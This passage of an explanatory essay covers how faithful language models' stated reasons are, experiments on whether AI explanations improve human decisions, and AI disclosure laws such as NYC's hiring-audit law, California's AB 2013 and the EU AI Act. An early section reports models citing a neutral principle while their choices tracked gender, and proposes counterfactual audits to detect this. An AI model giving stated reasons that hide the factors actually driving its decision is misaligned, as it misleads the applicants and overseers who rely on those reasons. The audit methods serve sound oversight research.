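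Tracing a calculation is also slow and incomplete. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words, and that its method captured only a fraction of the total computation. Tracing can help people investigate a suspicious decision, but they can't yet use it to verify every letter a lender sends.

### People and language models compared

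Both people and language models can give plausible reasons that are wrong, but an investigator has more ways to check a model.

| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding the same case again** | May remember the first decision | Can start afresh many times, although the answer may vary |
| **Changing one fact** | Hard to do without the person noticing | Easy to do for thousands of cases |
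| **Examining the internal process** | Nobody can trace most decisions through the brain | Researchers can trace and alter parts of the calculation |
| **Keeping to a stated reason** | May feel bound by it, at least for a while | Has no such pressure, and may not have the earlier reason in the text it reads |

The last difference favours people, if Peters is right that stating a reason commits a person to acting on it. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

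A lender could include its rules and earlier reasons in the text the model reads for each application, which might make the model more consistent but would not guarantee it. *Position* (2026) proposes training models to be consistent by changing the factors identified as decisive in their reasoning and checking whether their decisions change as the reasoning implies. That could make stated reasons more accurate, but would not by itself reveal a factor missing from the reasoning.

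### What would justify trusting a stated reason

An auditor can check a language model's stated reasons the same way as a lender's refusal letters, by changing the facts they cite. If the stated reasons are complete, changing anything else should not change the output beyond the normal variation between runs. Completeness is harder to test because there are so many unstated factors. Arcuschin and colleagues' search could help an auditor choose which to test, although it might still miss some.

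An auditor could start by running 1,000 applications several times unchanged to see how many decisions vary between runs, then change only the applicants' religion and run them again. If about 1% of decisions vary without any change, a similar amount of variation after the change of religion would be reassuring, provided it didn't lean towards approval or refusal. A net shift of 37 decisions towards either would be a serious failure if the model's reasons rarely mentioned religion, even if late payments did affect every decision where the model cited them.

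An auditor could plant factors that are known to change the decision and measure how often the model fails to report them. The best model in Young's test left out about one in ten. The model's reasons should also pass Zerilli's predictive test on new applications. If the model passed all these tests, people would have good grounds to trust its reasons for that kind of decision, but the auditor would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model.

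If an applicant suspects discrimination, the lender could run the application 100 times with the applicant's religion mentioned and 100 times without it, then tell the applicant how often the model approved each version. That way, the applicant doesn't have to rely on the model's stated reason.

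## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Even a faithful explanation does little to help a loan officer who ignores it, or who becomes more willing to accept bad advice after reading it. Researchers have tested explanations on thousands of people but haven't all measured the same outcome.

### Trust, understanding and correct decisions

A loan officer who trusts a model believes its advice is good, while one who understands it can, for example, predict how it would score a new applicant. Neither trust nor understanding guarantees correct decisions. The officer may trust a model that is often wrong, or understand a model perfectly and still not notice that the late payments in an applicant's file belong to someone else.

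In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Seven studies reported that measures such as explanations improved appropriate reliance, five reported that they made it worse, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so they are weak evidence about experienced loan officers or doctors.

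Explanations that people like may not help them make better decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and another method on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but this does not show that they improve diagnoses.

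Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation was available gave people a false sense that they understood an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. For example, a lender that puts a "How we calculated this" link beside each score might make its loan officers less critical of the scores, even if none of them clicks the link.

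### Readable models and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway, and the same predicted prices. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

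In the first experiment, participants saw ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model was badly wrong about the odd ones. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better, but they were no more likely to follow its good predictions. People who could see a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people who couldn't.

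The researchers suspected that people overlooked the unusual apartments because the formula gave them too much to look at. The later experiments support this. The disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual apartments, and also when people had to make their own estimate before they saw the model. A lender could easily flag unusual cases or require an estimate before showing the model.

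The result weakens one argument for simple models, that people who can read a model will catch its mistakes. However, amateurs glancing at a formula between estimates are very different from the doctors who went through the pneumonia model and found the misleading asthma term. A readable model may help people more when they inspect a system in advance than when they check each of its outputs.

### Clinicians and a biased model

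In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues described nine patients with acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They asked these clinicians how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. HealthDay (2023) reports that two of the cases came without AI advice, to measure how accurate the clinicians were by themselves. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

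Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) found that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and explanations than without AI. Accuracy was 11.3 points lower with a systematically biased model, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The 4.4-point gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it overstates what the explanations contributed.

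In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said researchers still have a lot to do to develop better explanation tools. Better tools might work, but a hospital shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard against bias until it has tested them on biased predictions. The study used written cases, whereas clinicians with a real patient could examine the patient again or order another test.

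### Averages across many studies

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people had to choose between options. Haag divided the difference in average accuracy between two groups by how much accuracy typically varied between people. On this measure, people given AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 higher than people with no help, but only 0.09 higher than people given AI advice alone. If accuracy typically varies by 12 percentage points between people, AI advice with explanations adds about six correct decisions per 100, and the explanations account for only about one of those.

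Even this estimate may be too high. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.28 in the four studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, in those with a low risk. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. The benefit was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, so a counterfactual explanation that would be very useful to a refused applicant may do nothing for the officer who makes the decision.

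In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied a harder test to 106 experiments, asking whether a person and an AI system together did better than the better of the two alone. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, a system 90%, and the two together 87%. The system has helped the doctor, but patients would be better off with the system alone.

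On average, the combinations failed this test, and they did particularly badly on decision tasks. They tended to pass when the people were better than the AI at the task. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence affected whether the combinations passed. This does not prove that explanations are useless, since one could still improve the doctor's 87% to 88%, but it is evidence against the hope that they will usually let people correct a system that is better than they are.

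### When better advice means less effort

People may also stop checking advice because it is usually good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. The applications described real people who had taken a mathematics test in an international survey, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates the recruiters should have picked. Some recruiters got no AI advice, and others got advice that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those who got advice knew how accurate it was, and more accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

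The recruiters with the 75% system did better than those with the 85% system, and spent longer on each application. The difference in performance was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not when only the decision whether to interview was counted. Both groups did better on average than recruiters without AI. More experienced recruiters, who were more likely to think for themselves, accounted for most of the 75% group's advantage.

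Dell'Acqua's finding is evidence that people pay less attention when they expect good advice, which is part of Buijsman's argument that a system's accuracy doesn't guarantee good outcomes. It is not a good reason to buy a worse system. Dell'Acqua didn't test explanations either, although an explanation that makes a system seem more competent might reduce effort in the same way.

People also ignore good advice. In an experiment that Buijsman describes, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those without help were right 55.5% of the time, while those advised by a system with 86% accuracy were right only 53.9% of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Telling people how accurate a system is may not solve this. In another experiment that Buijsman cites, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and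 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

### Heatmaps in a factory and a hospital

The strongest favourable result comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers to check 200 product images each for faults such as missing components. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product and a quality score from an AI system. Some workers also saw a heatmap that coloured the places where the system had detected a possible defect.

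Workers with heatmaps found 93.0% of the defective products, compared with 82.0% for workers without them. They were no slower, taking about five seconds per image. Almost three-quarters of them were more accurate than the AI system alone, unlike most of the combinations of people and AI in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The task copied the workers' normal job, so the result is more realistic than most, although it comes from one shift at one factory.

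In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays each. Heatmaps raised their accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, averaged over X-rays with and without lesions. Radiologists with heatmaps and those without both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmaps helped by reducing false alarms. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the system's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises another study, in which 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant.

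Such differences may arise because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes the answer easier to check, and do little when checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task without help.

This fits the factory result well. A worker can compare the highlighted component with the picture of a faultless product and see at once whether something is missing. A highlighted patch of lung shows a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to work out what the patch is.

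### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn almost any prediction into a fluent argument. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how such arguments affect the accuracy of people's decisions. The 320 participants, recruited online, judged either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

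None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right, though neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that much of the extra reliance in the groups with explanations was on wrong predictions. This finding therefore needs repeating, but it would explain why people did not become more accurate when they followed a fairly accurate system more often.

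In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found that explanations slightly improved accuracy by making people more likely to follow advice, whether or not it was correct. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in German advertisements were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that it was correct for about 75% of them. Per 100 cars, explanations led to about 3.5 more correct decisions where the advice was right and about 0.6 fewer where it was wrong. Accuracy rose because the advice was usually right; people did not become better at telling when it was wrong. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, compared with the roughly 75% it would have achieved by accepting all the advice.

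More detail about the system did not help participants spot its mistakes either. Those who saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications overruled 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who saw only the overall verdict. When the two verdicts agreed, participants took this as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had made sure that agreement did not make correct advice more likely.

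Results can also differ between tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation did not raise accuracy further (48.8%), but it made them more confident.

The researchers then gave 80 other people logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw explanations from a language model scored 72.5%, better than the AI. Explanations by human experts raised the score only to 55.5%. Each group had just 20 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

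Four of these experiments measured separately how people responded to correct and incorrect advice.

| Effect of adding explanations | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heatmaps (Senoner and colleagues) | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Radiologists, heatmaps (Senoner and colleagues) | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Used-car prices, written reasons (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
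| Logic questions, written reasons (Cohen and colleagues) | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

For the logic questions, the last column counts only the cases where people also found the right answer. Explanations made people follow correct advice more often in every experiment, but only the factory workers and the people answering logic questions also became better at rejecting wrong advice. This difference would not be visible in an overall accuracy score, because all four groups became more accurate.

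### When explanations help

In the favourable results, people had a chance to notice when an explanation was wrong. The factory workers could compare the highlighted spot with a picture, and people answering a logic question could check each step of an argument against the text. A written argument that a car is overpriced gives a buyer much less to check, because it can sound reasonable whether or not the price is fair. Being able to check an explanation isn't always enough, though, or the experts' explanations of the logic questions would have helped more.

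To benefit from an explanation, people also need knowledge that the system lacks, and enough time and motivation to use it. A radiologist with hundreds of scans to read may treat a heatmap as a reason to move on to the next scan. Simple changes to how people work, such as asking them to decide before they see the system's advice or warning them about unusual cases, may improve decisions more than a better explanation would.

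This suggests that explanations will help loan officers catch some mistakes but not others. An officer who reads that late payments led to a high risk score can ask the applicant about them and discover that they belong to somebody else. But the officer cannot check whether an applicant with a correct file will repay, so a fluent explanation could easily make the officer more willing to accept the score without improving the decision.

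### A field trial

A lender could test whether explanations improve its loan officers' decisions by randomly assigning the officers to four groups for at least six months. The first group would work without the model, the second would see only its scores, the third would see the scores with an explanation for each case, and the fourth would see the scores with a link to a general description of the model. If the fourth group relied on the scores as heavily as the third, the officers would be responding to the mere availability of information, as Ostinelli and colleagues found, rather than to the content of the explanations. Six months would also be long enough to show whether officers stop reading explanations once the novelty wears off, which an hour-long experiment cannot show.

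The researchers would have to judge the officers by how the loans turned out, not by how much the officers liked the explanations. The lender would again have to approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. It should also add some invented files with known errors, including some where the model is biased against a group, and stop any decision on them before it reaches a customer. These files would test whether explanations protect against the kind of failure that misled Jabbour's clinicians.

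The trial would have to be large. Suppose the model is wrong about one applicant in ten, and officers who see only the scores catch 40% of its mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%, the researchers would need about 1,500 mistakes, and so about 15,000 decisions, in each group. They would need more in practice, because decisions by the same officer tend to resemble each other.

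Researchers who test explanations with loan officers should report separately how often the officers accepted correct scores and how often they rejected wrong ones. If explanations raised both rates, the lender would have good reason to pay for them. If officers only accepted more scores, correct and wrong alike, any gain in accuracy would come from deferring to the model, and the lender could get the same gain without explanations by telling officers to overrule it less often. A hospital could run the same trial with scans and could more easily establish who was right, because biopsies and follow-up visits would eventually reveal most of the mistakes.

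## What disclosure laws have produced

Governments have required disclosure without waiting for trials like these. New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and California and the EU now make AI developers describe their training data. Unlike a right to an explanation, these laws make organisations publish information whether or not anyone asks for it. The results so far are mostly disappointing, partly because many organisations publish very little and partly because few people can use what they do publish.

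### Hiring audits in New York City

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, using

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

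If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Discrimination laws still apply.

Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) reports a search that continued until November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of them use software to track applicants.

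These counts don't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers could use the same tool slightly differently, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, is exempt, or has posted the audit on an obscure page. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, and it is a serious flaw in a law that relies on public scrutiny.

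Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer that publishes a poor impact ratio may be giving evidence to people who could sue it for much more. Nearly all the audits in Wright and colleagues' sample reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results chose not to publish them.

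Job seekers gained little from the audits that did appear. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that most of the employers that complied buried the information among other disclosures or wrote it in legal and technical jargon. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the study by Wright and colleagues, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use these documents. A candidate who found a worrying ratio could ask for a person to assess their application instead, but the employer could usually refuse.

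### What the audits left out

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours assembling 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. Just over half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The public would not have had this information without the law. However, in 83% of the audits, the auditors lacked the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out of their calculations.

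Missing demographic data can change an impact ratio a great deal. If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.9. But another 100 applicants may not have stated their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 90 of 300 women and the true ratio is 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio is about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. This is an extreme case, since applicants with missing data would rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

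Some audits contained almost no evidence about real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one audit used randomly generated scores for invented applicants, which can't show how a tool treats anyone. An auditor can also pool records from several employers, so a company may post an audit that includes no data on its own candidates. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

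Tools are also hard to follow over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a report from 2024, even though the law requires an audit every year. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

### Who checked the employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that auditors made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. It also reports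 that the department found one problem in what 32 companies had posted, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same material.

Because both offices looked at the same material, the difference must come from how they checked it. According to the Comptroller, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, which include routing complaints properly, training staff and asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. If it follows through, the law could work better than in its first two years. There is still no evidence on whether the law has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues think the gaps in disclosure make this impossible to determine.

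### Registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, after its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Entries explain in a standard format what an algorithm is for and how the organisation uses it. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. Many of the systems were still experiments, which may partly explain why so few were registered.

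The United Kingdom has a similar template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, but through policy rather than law, and departments that ignore it face no fines. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee noted that only 33 records were available in January 2025. Both registers have grown since then, but their growth doesn't show how many systems are still missing.

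New York City has the same problem with the list of agency algorithms it publishes each year under another law, Local Law 35. A city spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) said the list published in March 2026 had a record number of tools. But agencies report their own tools, so the record could mean they reported more fully or that they used more algorithms. The Dutch auditors' approach is more informative because they asked organisations what they used and then compared the answers with the register.

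### California's training-data summaries

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI available to people in the state to publish a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and has no exemption for small companies. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summaries must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

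The law does not specify how much detail to give on each topic, and the resulting summaries are vague. OpenAI describes the data for all its systems together. It names broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also names broad groups such as public internet data. An illustrator can't tell from these descriptions whether either company used a particular drawing.

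AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. California would probably have to enforce it through the state's general law against unfair business practices. The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosures.

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the law is too vague. In its motion for an injunction, xAI also argued that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual statements about a product, that they help people compare systems, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation, told the court that transparency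 laws can break large companies' control over information about their systems.

A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, the court had not ruled, and the law remained in force. The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so the constitutional questions could remain open for much longer.

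### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act also requires companies to publish a summary of the training data for any general-purpose model they provide in the EU, such as the models behind chatbots. These summaries are easier to compare than California's because the European Commission's AI Office has written a template for them. Providers that collect text or images from the web must name the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%. An illustrator could therefore check whether a model's developer drew heavily on the website that hosts their portfolio, but still not whether it used a particular picture.

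The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began. As of December 2026, the Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge their effect.

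Most of the other information the Act requires from these companies goes to regulators and business customers. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, encourages them to consider publishing more. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that companies that had signed the code scored 11.2 points higher out of 100 for transparency than those that hadn't. The code is unlikely to be the reason, because it came out partway through the researchers' assessment. Mistral, the only EU-based company in the study, scored lowest of those that had signed the whole code.

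### How much AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available measure of what developers of general-purpose models (also called foundation models) disclose, with or without legal pressure. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data or the energy it used for training. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average, so a company's score partly reflects how much effort it put into the process.

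The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Better-known developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35, while xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14. These scores are for the companies' main models in May 2025, which the leading developers have since replaced.

| Topic | Average share of indicators met |
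|---|---|
| Size, content and availability of training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power and environmental costs | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Release of the model and later updates | 69% |
| Safeguards for customers who build on the model | 75% |

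Companies disclose most about subjects that help them sell a product or set rules for its users. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only two gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without this information, a customer can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or just familiarity with the questions.

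The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the fall as a decline in transparency, but the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several indicators stricter, so a company could have lost points while disclosing as much as before.

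Other evidence does suggest that companies became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing specific facts. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not in 2025, even though its overall score was one of the highest.

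### Developers' reasons for saying little

Developers' most serious argument against disclosure is that it helps their competitors. xAI told the appeal court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is plausible for a list of unusual datasets or the exact mixture of data in a model, but much less plausible for a statement that a company uses public web pages, which everyone in the industry already knows. For sensitive details, a regulator could decide how much to release, as in the Austrian credit case.

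IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. It met all 34 indicators about how it built its model, and it was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. But IBM estimated that the model cost just $10 million. A company that has spent far more to overtake its rivals may have more to lose by explaining how it did so. IBM also sells to businesses, which may prefer a supplier that can tell them where its data came from. Wan and colleagues found that developers selling mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those selling to both businesses and consumers.

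Companies that declined to take part in the index also gave weaker reasons. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers gave participants four weeks to prepare a report and up to two more on request, a modest demand on a company that can afford to train a large model. Cost is a better argument for small developers, who have the same duties under AB 2013 as OpenAI.

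Wan and colleagues think the risk of copyright lawsuits also discourages companies from describing their data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and a detailed list of sources could lead to more such claims. This risk explains why voluntary disclosure stays low, but it is also an argument for a legal duty to disclose, since people with valid claims are among those who most need the information.

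Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to meet the index's criteria, although some companies say that openness would weaken their security. Openness can do so when it reveals details that would help an attacker. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about their security commitments by the end of 2024. Companies made some of the new disclosures because the index's researchers asked for them.

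### When disclosure had consequences

The laws differ most in who checks the disclosures and what happens to organisations that don't comply.

| | Format | Who checks | Penalty | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local Law 144** | Set statistics, but no standard layout or location | A city department, mostly after complaints | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Job seekers and their lawyers |
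| **Dutch and UK registers** | Standard template | Mostly the government itself, with occasional outside audits | None | Journalists and people affected by public decisions |
| **AB 2013** | Twelve topics, with little guidance on detail | California's Justice Department | None of its own | Copyright owners and customers |
| **EU summary** | Official template | The European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Copyright owners and customers |
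| **Transparency index** | 100 fixed indicators | Independent researchers | A low public score | Customers, journalists and lawmakers |

Local Law 144 shows that a fine achieves little if nobody looks for violations. The index's researchers cannot fine anyone, but they ask every company the same questions and publish the answers. In 2024, this led companies to release new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Participation dropped a year later, which shows the weakness of a voluntary system, because companies can leave whenever they like.

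The clearest changes came when somebody had both the information and the power to act on it. The Comptroller could inspect a city department's files and publish its failures, and the department agreed to change its procedures. In 2020, the UK's Home Office withdrew a tool that sorted visa applicants by risk, partly according to their nationality, after two campaign groups challenged it in court. The UK had no algorithm register then. An entry in one would have made the tool easier to discover, but the applicants would still have needed lawyers. The correction of the biased hospital algorithm is another example. We can't tell from a few such varied cases how much the information and the power to act each mattered.

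A standard format makes this kind of scrutiny easier. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them together in a machine-readable format. They also want employers to keep old audits online and give each tool a version number. These changes would have saved the researchers much of their work and made it easy to see which employers had missed a year.

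They would not solve the problem of null compliance, because an employer could still decide the law did not apply and file nothing. The city could fix this by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool the law covers. The department could then treat a missing document as a violation and check a random sample of the statements by asking those employers to show how they choose whom to interview.
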